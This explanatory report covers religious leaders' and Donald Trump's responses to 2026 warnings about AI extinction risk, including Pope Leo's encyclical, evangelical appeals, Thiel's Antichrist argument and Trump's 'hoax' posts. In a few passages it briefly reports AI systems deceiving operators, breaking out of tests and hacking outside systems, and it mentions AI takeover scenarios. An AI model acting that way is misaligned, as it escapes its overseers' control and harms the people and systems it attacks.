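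According to Wikipedia's article on *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo presented the encyclical in person to an audience that included AI experts. Popes usually leave this to cardinals. One of the experts was Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic known for research into what happens inside neural networks. He was a fitting choice because the encyclical calls AI systems poorly understood, and his field tries to explain how they work.

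Judging by Leo's reply, Olah invited the Church to work with the people who build AI. Leo thanked him "in a special way" for coming and accepted, in the name of the Church, his "invitation to walk together". Leo said they would listen, speak and look for a way forward for humanity. Olah was the only participant Leo thanked by name.

The day after he signed the encyclical, Leo also set up a Commission on Artificial Intelligence to continue the work, according to a commentary likewise titled *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026). The commission brings together seven Vatican institutions, which take turns coordinating it. This arrangement suits a subject that touches doctrine, education, diplomacy and work. But it gives no single department lasting responsibility for AI, so the commission's influence will depend heavily on the pope's own interest.

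The same commentary is too generous in crediting the Church with being the first major institution to offer ethical guidance for the age of AI. Governments had adopted the Bletchley Declaration two and a half years before the Church issued its encyclical in May 2026, and the EU's AI Act was already law. Unlike guidance from governments or companies, an encyclical is religious teaching that Catholics are expected to take to heart.

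### The pope and the September warnings

Warnings from inside the AI companies peaked in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the risk of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. At a press conference on 28 September, three days after speaking at UNESCO, Pope Leo said that he was not "in panic mode", but that people should take the experts' concerns seriously. He also said that fears of rogue AI, which Trump called a hoax that same month, were not "fake news".

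The substance of Leo's statement was not new, since the cardinals had already written in January 2025 that the danger demanded serious attention. But this time the pope made the point himself, during a public dispute over whether the danger was real, and he backed the credibility of the people giving the warnings. He did not adopt anyone's date or probability, so he would not be proved wrong if the forecast in *AI 2027* failed.

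Pope Leo XIV's position resembles Rishi Sunak's in October 2023. Both men asked people to stay calm while taking AI risk seriously, which is consistent as long as the seriousness leads to action. Sunak followed his speech with an institute that tests AI models, but Leo has no comparable means of acting.

Remarks to reporters also carry much less authority than an encyclical. A bishop can cite *Magnifica humanitas* when preaching about concentrated power, but on extinction he can cite only a paragraph in a note issued under another pope and an answer at a press conference.

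### Too close, too mild or about right

Some critics think the Vatican has come too close to Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI and Google for customers, investors and influence over regulation, and which sold shares to the public later in 2026. A pope's thanks are useful to such a company, especially one that presents itself as more careful than its rivals. The suspicion grows when the Vatican and Anthropic want the same thing, as when Anthropic called for a way to pause development ten days after Leo published his defence of a slower pace.

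The encyclical itself is the best evidence against the charge. Anthropic trains its models on values its own staff wrote down, and paragraph 107 objects to a few people doing that, however good their intentions. If the Vatican had wanted to flatter Anthropic, it would hardly have argued that alignment is not enough. The criticism of the launch is harder to dismiss. Leo said that those who design AI and those affected by it must build the future together, but thanking only a designer by name favored one group over the other.

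Others wanted a stronger warning. If there is even a one in ten chance that AI kills everyone within a decade, it is odd to rank that danger below misuse, and even odder to discuss it mainly as an extension of modern warfare. Catholic teaching could support a firmer warning. The Church has an absolute rule against autonomous weapons, holding that no machine should choose to kill a person. It has set no comparable limit on building systems that their makers admit they may be unable to control, although such systems could kill far more people.

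The most likely defence is that a pope should not stake his authority on a forecast. If Leo declared extinction probable and the next decade passed quietly, he would damage his credibility on everything else he says about AI. A warning about power and dignity does not carry that risk, because the harms it describes are already visible. This is a good reason to avoid endorsing a forecast, but a weaker reason to avoid a conditional rule, because he would not need to estimate how likely disaster is to say that nobody should build what they cannot control.

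An essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, praises the Vatican's approach while dismissing existential risk as theoretical. That reading has some support in *Antiqua et Nova*, which also calls the risks theoretical but says in the same sentence that they deserve attention. Leo's September remarks make it even harder to cite him against the warnings. People who admire the Church for concentrating on present harms are right about its emphasis, but the Church has not dismissed existential risk.

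### What a pope can change

The pope's most direct power is over the Church itself. Catholic hospitals, schools and universities around the world can put his teaching into practice. For example, *Antiqua et Nova* states that a person, not AI, must make decisions about a patient's treatment, a rule that Catholic hospitals could adopt immediately. Bishops can also take the encyclical to their own governments, using the local language and their knowledge of local politics.

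However, none of these institutions trains a frontier model. The Church has much less authority over the few companies whose systems worry the forecasters than over the people who use AI. It can reach those companies' employees only by appealing to their individual consciences.

The pope can persuade Catholic legislators but cannot instruct them. Vance, the clearest example, praised the encyclical and cited Leo to the Air Force cadets but announced no new rule. An encyclical may have more effect on politicians who already lean towards regulation, because it lets them describe a technical subject as a moral one and helps them justify regulation to religious voters.

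The Church has more to offer through diplomacy. In one day at the G7, Francis had meetings scheduled with the leaders of the United States, France, Canada, India, Brazil, Turkey and Ukraine, among others, while ControlAI had hardly any access to ministers. The Holy See, the Church's central government, also has diplomatic relations with most states and no AI industry of its own to protect, so it could plausibly host talks between rivals who would not meet on each other's territory.

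The Holy See's greatest handicap is that it has had no full diplomatic relations with Beijing since the 1950s. That relationship matters most because Vance objected to a pause on the grounds that China might not join one. The Holy See's record on weapons also gives reason for caution about its influence. In June 2024, Francis asked the G7 to ban lethal autonomous weapons, with the heads of several leading military powers present. Two years later, Leo was still receiving reports of weapons that people could hardly govern.

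Both popes acknowledged the limits of their office. "We do not possess technical answers," Leo said at the launch, adding that the Church did not want to displace those with expertise. Francis had told the G7 that everyone must use AI well but that "the onus is on politics" to make good use possible.

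## How have other religious leaders responded?

A few American evangelicals have gone further than either pope by calling for a ban on superintelligence. Their opinion matters in Washington because evangelical voters are among Trump's most loyal supporters. Southern Baptists, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, have been more cautious as a body. Their official statements deal more with human dignity and the use of AI in churches than with catastrophe.

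### A letter to "the AI President"

On 21 May 2025, the day Douthat's interview with Vance came out, the Reverends Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez sent Trump an open letter about AI. Billy Perrigo reported in *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* that Moore had served on the evangelical board of Trump's first presidential campaign. Rodriguez, who leads the National Hispanic Christian Leadership Conference, had spoken at Trump's 2017 inauguration. Fox News counted 18 signatories. The list stayed open and now includes Doug Clay, who heads the Assemblies of God, a large Pentecostal denomination.

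The Future of Life Institute's letter *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025) credits Divine Providence with making Trump the world's leader on AI. It asks him to have a new advisory council or an existing body consider what AI should do as well as what it can do. The ministers wanted tools that cure diseases, "but not autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". They also wrote of the AI race, "There is no alternative. We must win," and said they did not want AI to slow down.

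These positions are compatible if the race is for better medicine and a stronger economy, because the United States can win that race without building a superintelligence. But Trump had embraced the idea of a race with China to reach AGI, as Perrigo notes, and a country that wins that race will have come close to building the machines the ministers oppose. Moore and Rodriguez did not say what the United States should do if China built them first.

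The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce existential risk from AI, hosts the letter on its website, and its staff sent it to journalists. The institute had also organized the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. The ministers' views may be entirely their own, but the institute's involvement makes their appeal weaker evidence that alarm was spreading through churches independently.

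### The Statement on Superintelligence

The institute organized a much broader appeal five months later, on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*, which now has more than 71,000 signatories, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". A note above the statement lists human extinction among the possible dangers, along with economic obsolescence and the loss of civil liberties.

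Under the second condition, the ban would stay in place until enough people wanted a superintelligence, even if scientists agreed that it would be safe. The statement leaves open who would decide that scientists agreed and how much public support would be enough, so a legislature that adopted it would have to settle both. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who signed the statement, said it was not a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures.

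*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Chase Hardin, 2026) lists three religious figures among the prominent signatories: Johnnie Moore, Walter Kim of the National Association of Evangelicals, and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advises the pope on AI. Moore repeated his letter's line about machines nobody can control and added that creating superintelligent machines was "not only unacceptably dangerous and immoral, but also completely unnecessary".

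That goes further than the statement, which would accept such a machine once it was safe and popular, because neither condition would make an immoral machine acceptable. Kim objected more mildly, opposing a race to superintelligence "without clear and morally informed parameters", which leaves room for building it with such parameters. Moore had opposed the same machines in May, but had then asked the president only for a council.

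### Other faiths

The day after the statement came out, Kim and Moore signed another in Rome with Jewish leaders and scholars, including Rabbi David Bashevkin. Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders* reports that the signatories want humans to keep control of AI. That principle would rule out the takeover that forecasters describe, but it also covers a doctor's right to overrule a diagnostic program, so signing the statement does not show that someone expects a catastrophe.

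The widest agreement between religions is the Rome Call, the set of principles that Pope Francis welcomed in 2020. Jewish and Muslim leaders signed it in January 2023, and Justin Welby, then Archbishop of Canterbury, followed in April 2024. Buddhist, Hindu and other leaders joined them that July at a meeting in Hiroshima. The Vatican's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024) describes the meeting as bringing together eleven world religions and sixteen new signatories. The Rome Call's principles are transparency, inclusion, accountability, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. They suit systems such as a bank's lending software much better than a superintelligence, and they do not address extinction.

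Religious leaders have made a more specific demand about weapons. In April 2026, 20 of them wrote to Congress that a decision to take a life "must never be delegated to a machine", Axios (2026) reported. They pointed out that the Defense Department's rule on human judgement is vague and the defense secretary can change it at any time without asking Congress. Pope Francis had asked the G7 for a similar ban two years earlier.

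### Can a machine end the world if God decides when it ends?

Delegates to the Southern Baptist Convention's annual meeting adopted the resolution *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies* in June 2023, two weeks after the extinction statement. The resolution does not mention extinction or loss of control. The delegates wanted to approach AI with hope, avoiding both "uncritical embrace" and "fearful rejection", and asked governments and companies to develop and regulate it with the utmost care.

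They ended by affirming their faith that God, in his own time and way, "will bring the world to its appropriate end", and that no technology will ever usurp his power. The idea had already appeared in a 2019 evangelical statement led by the denomination's Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC). The Christian Post quoted the statement's advice that Christians "must not fear the future or any technological development", because God is sovereign over history.

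Taken strictly, this belief leaves little room for accidental extinction, since an engineering mistake could not end human history before God chose to. It gives much less reassurance about lesser disasters. Christians who trust God with the end of history have still lived through plagues and world wars, and the belief would not be contradicted by an AI disaster that killed a billion people or a permanent loss of control that left humanity alive. The delegates evidently did not think that God's sovereignty made regulation unnecessary.

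The denomination has since paid more attention to its own use of the technology. Jill Waggoner (2026), in *Lifeway, SBC Leaders Respond to Research Findings*, describes a statement Southern Baptist leaders issued that June to guide pastors in using AI. The same week, delegates adopted 11 resolutions, none specifically about AI. According to Baptist Message's *Messengers adopt 2026 SBC resolutions* (2026), the closest says that digital tools cannot replace a church that meets in person. Yaffee (2026), in *‘No machine bears the image of God’*, reported that in November, two months after the warnings from Anthropic's staff, Alabama's Baptist mission board reminded believers that AI is a tool that does not supersede faith in God or the Bible.

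Russell Moore, who led the ERLC when it issued the 2019 statement, sounded more worried in September 2026. In *AI Tech Bros Seem Awful. They Might Be Telling Us the Truth*, a column for the evangelical magazine *Christianity Today*, Moore (2026) asked why nobody seemed to care that the heads of the leading AI companies agreed their systems were almost beyond human control. His alarm is compatible with the confession, because a believer can be confident about how history ends and still object to what a company does in the meantime.

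### Prophecy, idols and Babel

Some preachers see the warnings as a sign that biblical prophecy is coming true. Joseph Hutchinson, a Baptist pastor in Orangeburg, South Carolina, opened a Sunday sermon with the Book of Revelation and told his congregation that "AI wants to be God". Tim Higgins (2026) reported in *AI Has a God Problem* that Hutchinson, who has preached for about 50 years, now hears more anxiety about AI than about war or the economy. Hutchinson said that when people predict doom, others conclude that "the preacher must have been right".

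People who think Revelation foretells an AI catastrophe can easily believe the forecasts, but they have less reason to act on them because they may doubt that Congress can prevent the disaster. The campaign group Secure AI Now, which recruits pastors, instead compares them to Ezekiel, whom God appointed as a watchman. In the Bible, the watchman sounds a trumpet when he sees an army coming so that people can save themselves. This kind of prophecy succeeds if the disaster never happens, and most AI forecasters hope the same for their own warnings.

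Others worry more about how people treat AI than about what it might do. The main fear in *Religion And Rogue AI* (religionprof, 2026) is that people will treat the work of their own hands as divine, not that AI will become sentient and rebel. The cardinals gave a similar warning about idolatry in *Antiqua et Nova*. Idols in the Bible are powerless, though, while the forecasters worry about how powerful superintelligence would be.

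The story of the Tower of Babel, in which people try to build a tower to heaven and God scatters them, is closer to the forecasts because the danger comes from the builders' own ambition. David Wilkinson, an astrophysicist and minister at Durham University, used it in Evangelicals Now's *AI takeover* to argue that people have long looked to technology for fame, fortune and a security that doesn't depend on God. He thought that companies promising utopia and politicians and media fearing Armageddon were all hyping AI, and he advised caution.

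The other British Christians interviewed there, speaking for themselves and not for their denominations, were mostly sceptical of extinction. John Wyatt, a research scientist, called the possibility "overblown" but expected AI agents to be capable of catastrophic damage to computer systems. David Watts, a biophysicist, argued that robots need electricity and people do not, and that rival superintelligent factions would probably end up in some form of mutually assured destruction. The human species can survive without electricity, but modern cities depend on it for water and food. Mutually assured destruction between the factions would also endanger the people living among them.

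### Peter Thiel and the Antichrist

Peter Thiel, Vance's former employer and campaign donor, draws the opposite lesson from the Bible. He has lectured on the Antichrist, a deceiver whom many Christians expect to take power before the end of the world. He explained his argument to Douthat in June 2025.

Thiel accepts that nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and AI could cause a catastrophe. But he argues that frightened people will want somebody to prevent it, and that only a world government could, since a dangerous technology could appear anywhere. Such a government would have no rival to restrain it, and its subjects would have nowhere to flee. Thiel therefore expects the Antichrist to gain power by talking constantly about existential risk and promising "peace and safety", a phrase from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians. On this view, people who campaign for a global ban on superintelligence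 are preparing the way for a tyrant, even if they don't intend to.

He has identified a real drawback of a worldwide ban. To enforce it, somebody would have to monitor large data centres in every country that has them, and governments do not always give up emergency powers when the emergency ends. But his step from international rules to a single world government is weak, because states have limited the spread of nuclear weapons for half a century through treaties and inspections while remaining separate and often hostile. The agreement in *AI 2040* likewise depends on two rival powers, each able to destroy the other's computing hardware.

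Tyranny could also arise without any regulation, because a company or government with sole control of a superintelligence would have no rivals either. Douthat made a related objection to Thiel, saying that an Antichrist who wanted to control the world would have good use for the surveillance and military technology that Thiel invests in.

Christian teaching gives further grounds for doubt. Paul writes that destruction will come suddenly while people are saying "peace and safety". His description of people who wrongly feel secure fits an official who dismisses the danger at least as well as a campaigner who warns of it. And if God alone decides when the world ends, as Southern Baptists confess, regulating AI can hardly bring the date forward. People can also oppose uncontrollable machines on religious grounds without wanting a world government. Ted Peters, an emeritus professor at the Graduate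 Theological Union in California, for example, signed the letter to Trump, which asked for a national advisory council and an American victory in the AI race.

Gizmodo's *With the Flames of Hell Licking at His Feet* cites a report that Thiel told Vance to ignore the pope's moral advice, including on AI. The report comes from Letters from Leo, a publication that follows the pope. Vance publicly praised the encyclical, so if Thiel did give that advice, Vance did not fully follow it.

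### Have the appeals changed anything?

The Future of Life Institute published a national poll with its October 2025 statement. According to Hardin, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable, and 73% wanted robust regulation. Only 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95% of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence, but that does not follow, because someone who wants more regulation, or has no opinion, may still want to win the race.

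The published figures do not separate believers from everyone else. Even if they did, they could not show whether Moore's or Kim's support had persuaded anyone, because the institute released them on the same day as the statement. Measuring that effect would take surveys of the same congregations before and after their leaders spoke.

Hutchinson's account suggests that congregations can also influence their clergy. He preached on AI because his congregation of about 150 people kept asking him about it. They could have heard the warnings from many places, including religious media. On 14 September, the Christian broadcaster CBN carried *'Gambling with Our Lives'* (2026), a CBN News report on the AI executives' fears. Clergy may soon have more material for answering such questions. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) and the group AI and Faith are preparing discussion guides and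 short videos for congregations, with support from the Future of Life Institute.

AI companies have been more receptive than the White House. PBS News' *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion* (2026) reports that executives are seeking advice from leaders of various faiths because they accept that they cannot answer moral questions alone. But seeking advice does not oblige a company to delay releasing a model.

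Moore and Rodriguez had better access to the president than most campaigners, and they had worded their letter to please him. Even so, the AI Action Plan published two months later contained no warning of extinction, and Trump later dismissed such fears as a hoax.

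## Why does Donald Trump call the warnings a hoax?

Trump first called an AI takeover a hoax on 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei asked AI companies to slow down and seven weeks before the midterm elections. He and his allies argue that predictions of doom have failed before, that China will not slow down, that AI is making the United States richer, and that the companies asking for rules would profit from them. The points about China and growth are reasons not to slow down even if the danger is real, while the other two are reasons to doubt the warnings.

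### Remarks from the 2024 campaign

Trump had called AI frightening before. In February 2024 he told the Fox Business host Maria Bartiromo that it was "maybe the most dangerous thing out there", The Washington Times (2024) reported. He had recently seen a fake video of himself giving a speech about somebody's product. That June he told the YouTuber Logan Paul about a fake advertisement in which his voice and lips were perfect, and called it "alarming", according to the Washington Examiner's *Social media influencer Logan Paul interviews former President Donald Trump*.

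Smith (2025), in *Trump is betting his presidency on AI. Can he sell it?*, says that Trump barely mentioned AI during the campaign and discussed it in most depth with Paul. Trump worried that a deepfake, a convincing fake video or recording, could start a nuclear war. He also mentioned people who say AI will take over the human race, without saying that he agreed. He concluded that AI was coming anyway and that the United States had to be ahead of China.

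In these remarks, Trump feared that people would use AI to deceive others, and he was already making his argument about China. The remarks don't show that he once believed the catastrophe forecasts and later changed his mind.

### The "Hoax Buster" posts

On 14 September Trump published six posts about AI on Truth Social. He called himself "the Hoax Buster" and said the idea of robots marching into cities was wilder than the investigation into his links with Russia or the "Global Warming Scam". He called opponents of AI "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers" and accused Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel", according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026).

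He also wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) adds that Trump called Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, while Huang was recording a podcast. Huang put him on speaker, and they agreed that people were too alarmed about AI.

Trump said a single "SICK conspiracy" was working against both AI and data centers, and that only China was happy about it. But the people who oppose data centers often have little in common with those who warn about AI. Someone who objects to a data center because of the local electricity bill may have no opinion about whether AI could cause human extinction. Data centers had become a major issue in the midterms, and the new warnings had sent share prices down, so Trump had political reasons to answer both complaints at once.

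A hoax ordinarily means a claim spread by people who know it is false. Trump offered no evidence that Hinton, Hubinger or Coxon privately disbelieves his own warnings. Trump seems to use the word more loosely, for any campaign he considers both wrong and hostile to him.

### From the United Nations to "super intelligence"

On 22 September Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. He also compared people who fear AI with people who fear climate change. Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026) shows that he had made the same comparison the day before. Other leaders at the meeting asked for more control. Henry Hoffmann, who chairs the computer science department at the University of Chicago, told Borenstein (*Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*,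 2026) that the UN's secretary-general had turned the subject into a science-fiction film and Trump had turned it into "a nonissue".

Trump also announced a new name for the technology. He said that the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake" and that AI was amazing, "but we have to be careful". Kovac (2026) notes in *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* that days earlier Trump had asked his followers to choose between "superior", "extreme" and "supreme" intelligence. In a later poll, 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence".

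Trump made the name official on 29 September with an executive order, described in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Federal agencies must write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI" in letters, press statements, websites and reports. Existing rules, contracts and grants keep the old wording. The legal definition of the technology stays the same for now, but Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new one for Congress.

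The order makes it harder to discuss the forecasts clearly. Researchers reserve "superintelligence", one word, for machines that far surpass people. Under the order, the federal term "super intelligence" covers everything US law already counts as AI, including software that sorts applications or predicts sales. An official who promises to promote super intelligence may mean better weather forecasts, while a senator who wants to ban superintelligence means something that does not exist yet. As Jason Blazakis points out in Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), the president chose the word that people who expect extinction use for the machines they fear.

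### A "morally binding" accord

The same day, Trump had lunch at the White House with the heads of the main AI companies. *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Vance, Bessent and House Speaker Mike Johnson also attended. Trump then signed an accord with Amodei, Huang, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Greg Brockman of OpenAI.

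The companies promised to set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check whether they work, and have a committee of each board review the results. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that some companies were already doing part of this or had promised to. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and planned to appoint about ten people to oversee it. The accord has no legal force, although the signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

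The signatories disagreed about what they had achieved. David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on AI, announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that companies should be trusted so much to police themselves after the summer's hacking incidents, and said the consequences of such incidents would grow as models improved.

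The accord is still a larger concession than Trump's posts would suggest. Fifteen days after calling the danger a hoax, he signed a document that includes a request for companies to let outsiders check their controls. He had also said that morning that he would never "stifle" AI, so he evidently does not think voluntary audits stifle it.

### "THE ENEMY" and the midterms

On 8 October Trump wrote that the White House considered anyone who said "artificial intelligence" instead of "super intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY!" He gave no further explanation, according to De La Garza (2026) in *Trump declares new 'enemy' of the White House*. He had little power to enforce this. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Donald Trump says anyone using the term ‘artificial intelligence’ is ‘the enemy’* that his order binds only federal agencies and that the courts limit how far a government can press newspapers and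 companies to change their vocabulary.

Democrats won the midterms in November, and their winning candidates in Nevada, Texas and Ohio had campaigned against new data centers and promised closer regulation of AI. Trump replied on 5 November that he was "100% in favor" of super intelligence, would work with states that wanted to become rich from it, and thought "only foolish leadership" would refuse (Porter, 2026, *Routed Trump Delivers Bizarre Lecture to 'Foolish' Leaders*). When share prices fell, he blamed Democrats and their voters. By then he was arguing about money, and the posts Porter quotes do not mention an AI takeover.

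### Have predictions of doom failed before?

At the UN, Trump said that "the very same people" who now expect AI to kill everyone had once said that global warming would kill everyone within 12 years. The 12-year figure goes back to an October 2018 report by the UN's climate panel, the IPCC. Its scientists estimated that if warming continued at the same rate, it would probably pass 1.5 °C above pre-industrial levels between 2030 and 2052, and 2030 was then 12 years away.

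According to Borenstein, they expected extreme weather to become more dangerous and calculated that cutting pollution could prevent 100 million premature deaths over the rest of the century. They did not write that everyone would die. Trump's version is closer to a remark by Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who said in January 2019 that the world would end in 12 years without action on the climate. She later said she had not meant it literally.

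Trump added that the planet had been cooling. It has warmed by about 0.45 °C in the past 12 years, according to US government measurements that Borenstein cites, and studies now project that it will pass the 1.5 °C threshold within a few years. The scientists' forecast is therefore coming true at the early end of their range. If the comparison with climate change is any guide to AI, it favours relying on what specialists wrote over politicians' interpretations of it.

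The people warning about AI are also mostly different from those who warned about climate change. Climate scientists wrote the 2018 report, whereas AI researchers and executives signed the 2023 extinction statement. Trump's view of climate change has varied. TIME reports that he tweeted in 2012 that the Chinese had invented global warming to hurt American manufacturing, but said in January 2020 that climate change was not a hoax.

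The history of AI offers a better argument for his side. OpenAI held back its GPT-2 language model in February 2019 for fear of misuse, then released it in full that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. In August 2025 Sacks wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He argued that the leading models performed at similar levels, whereas pessimists had expected one model to improve itself and leave the others behind.

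Sacks was right about the clustering, and several companies still compete at the frontier. The rest of his argument looks weaker now. He wrote more than a year before METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had sped up. *AI 2027*, the best-known of the narratives he had in mind, forecast automated research no earlier than 2027, so that prediction could not yet have failed in 2025.

Past failed predictions are also weak evidence about extinction, because nobody would be around to look back on a correct one. Forecasts of smaller events, such as AI systems deceiving their operators or breaking out of a test, are more informative, and some have come true. Many failed predictions are a good reason to ask for evidence before believing the next one, but Trump called the warnings false without discussing the evidence that their supporters offer.

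### Would a slowdown let China win?

"Whoever wins AI, wins," Trump wrote on 14 September, in a post quoted in The New Daily's *Trump* (2026). On the day of the accord he said there would be no "second place". The serious version of this argument accepts that the danger is real. If only American companies slow down, a Chinese company may still build the dangerous system, perhaps with less care, and the United States will have lost its influence over how it is built. A treaty might not help, because inspectors can find a large data center more easily than they can tell what its chips are computing.

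Chinese officials do talk about AI as a contest. The day before Trump's posts, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article calling it "the main battleground for global technological competition". He warned that foreign powers could use AI to endanger China's security, and singled out the hacking abilities of American models. The article fits Trump's picture of a race better than hopes for a joint slowdown.

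Yet the argument applies only to slowing down unilaterally, which few of the executives propose. Altman wrote that weekend that no amount of American competitive pressure "should justify recklessness", and asked for the government's help with international coordination. At the UN, Trump rejected international control of AI, the most obvious remedy for the problem he describes.

On 29 September, Trump gave a different reason for not wanting to go further than the channel for handling AI incidents that the United States and China had agreed on the previous week. "Why would I want to do anything?" he said, adding that the United States was leading by a lot. But a large lead weakens the claim that the country cannot risk a delay. The United States could accept the delay of two or three months that Amodei proposes and still be in front if it is a year ahead, but not if it is only three months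 ahead. Trump has not said how long he thinks the lead is.

The argument also assumes that whoever wins the race will control the AI it builds, which does not happen in the "race" ending of *AI 2027*. The case for racing therefore depends on how likely an AI takeover is, a question Trump dismisses by calling the warnings a hoax. Someone who puts the chance of a takeover at 1% and the chance of Chinese domination at 30% could reasonably want to race, but someone who accepts Hubinger's figure of more than 10% for extinction would first want to know how much of that risk comes from racing.

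### Growth as an argument against caution

Trump expects AI to be "bigger than the industrial revolution". Rugaber and colleagues agree that spending on data centers has sped up the American economy and lifted share prices, though they note that the gains in investment accounts went to people with higher incomes. Slowing AI development would put some of these gains at risk and delay any medicines AI might help discover. People alive now would bear those losses, whereas nobody knows whether the catastrophe would have happened without a slowdown.

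This is a good reason to ask how much a slowdown would cost, but it isn't evidence about whether AI is safe. Trump's estimate of AI's importance makes his confidence harder to understand, because a technology that could transform the economy more than steam power did could also do great harm if it went wrong. He could answer that AI will be powerful and still do as it is told, but to make that case he would have to discuss alignment, and he does not do so in the quoted posts and speeches.

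### Who would gain from regulation?

In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed the company for state laws that he thought were damaging start-ups. Axios reported in December 2026 that he had used the same term for Amodei's November plan.

The charge has some basis, because regulation does sometimes favor leading companies over their rivals. Safety staff, auditors and lawyers cost a small company nearly as much as a large one, so a rule that Anthropic could easily afford to follow might keep a start-up out of the market. Leading companies also tend to help design the tests, and are unlikely to propose one that they would fail. A company that gives its models away for anyone to download cannot supervise how people use them, so a law that required supervision could end its business without affecting Anthropic's.

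On 14 September, Trump made almost the opposite complaint, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". The same rules cannot both enrich these companies and bankrupt them. If Trump is right that the rules would bankrupt them, the executives are arguing against their own interests, which people usually do only when they are sincere.

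The history of tobacco regulation in America partly answers his question. In 2009 Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette company, supported a law that let the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco. Its competitors called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", because limits on advertising would protect Marlboro, the brand smokers already knew best. They had a point about Philip Morris's motives, but cigarettes still caused cancer, and nobody could have found that out by studying who would profit from the law.

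Amodei replied to Sacks within days of the 2025 accusation. He pointed out that SB 53, the California law on frontier models that Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its main requirements. He added that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so it would make no sense for the company to harm them.

That answers the complaint about start-ups well, but it is less convincing for rivals above the threshold, or for makers of downloadable models, who compete with Anthropic instead of buying from it. Amodei's 2026 plan also only partly fits the charge. Compulsory assessments and outside testing would favour companies that can already afford them. But the waiting period would apply to any company with a much stronger new model, which could easily be Anthropic, and would give its rivals time to catch up.

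A company's claims deserve less weight when it stands to gain from them. This does not weaken evidence that others can check, such as METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. It also gives little reason to discount warnings from Hinton and Bengio, who have no frontier AI company to protect.

Companies' actions are more informative than their statements when those actions go against their own interests. In a leaked prospectus described by Basu, Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and also set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. Companies have legal reasons to list every risk they can think of, so the warning proves little about what Anthropic's leaders believe, even though a prospectus is a strange place to invent a danger. OpenAI's decision on 28 September to halt the release of a new model over safety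 concerns is better evidence, because it went against the company's interests. The next day, however, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems.

People who play down the danger have interests too. Huang sells chips that would go unsold in a slowdown. Zuckerberg, who has also made light of runaway AI, is spending heavily on data centers. Trump has tied his record to a boom that depends on continued investment in AI, and Basu thinks Trump increasingly sees American dominance in AI as central to his legacy. Anyone who discounts Amodei's warnings because of his interests should discount these reassurances for the same reason, although these interests don't show that the reassurances are wrong.

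### Dissent on the right

Some of Trump's supporters side with the people he calls hoaxers. Steve Bannon, his former chief strategist, and the broadcaster Glenn Beck signed the Statement on Superintelligence, as Johnnie Moore did. Bannon distrusts the technology billionaires whom Trump invites to lunch, and that distrust can easily lead to the belief that they are building something reckless.

Republicans in office have opposed the administration mainly on other grounds. When the Senate removed the ban on state AI laws from the tax bill in July 2025, every Republican but one voted with the majority. Many of them wanted to protect children from chatbots or defend their states' rights. So the vote shows that Republicans will overrule Trump's advisers on AI, but not that they share Bannon's fear of superintelligence.

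### The president as guardrail

Trump's claim to be a sufficient guardrail is partly correct. He wrote that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, and that his administration had stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. A president can use existing law to act on a dangerous model within days, while Congress might need years to pass a new law.

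In *All Hail the Superior Intelligence?*, Cash (2026), a former CIA lawyer, objects to the idea that Trump alone should stand between the public and a technology he describes as superior. Cash thinks Trump's language makes legislators and regulators look unnecessary. A president can also protect the public this way only while he is paying attention and believes there is a danger, and Trump has said he does not believe there is one. His term ends in January 2029, before many of the dates that forecasters give.

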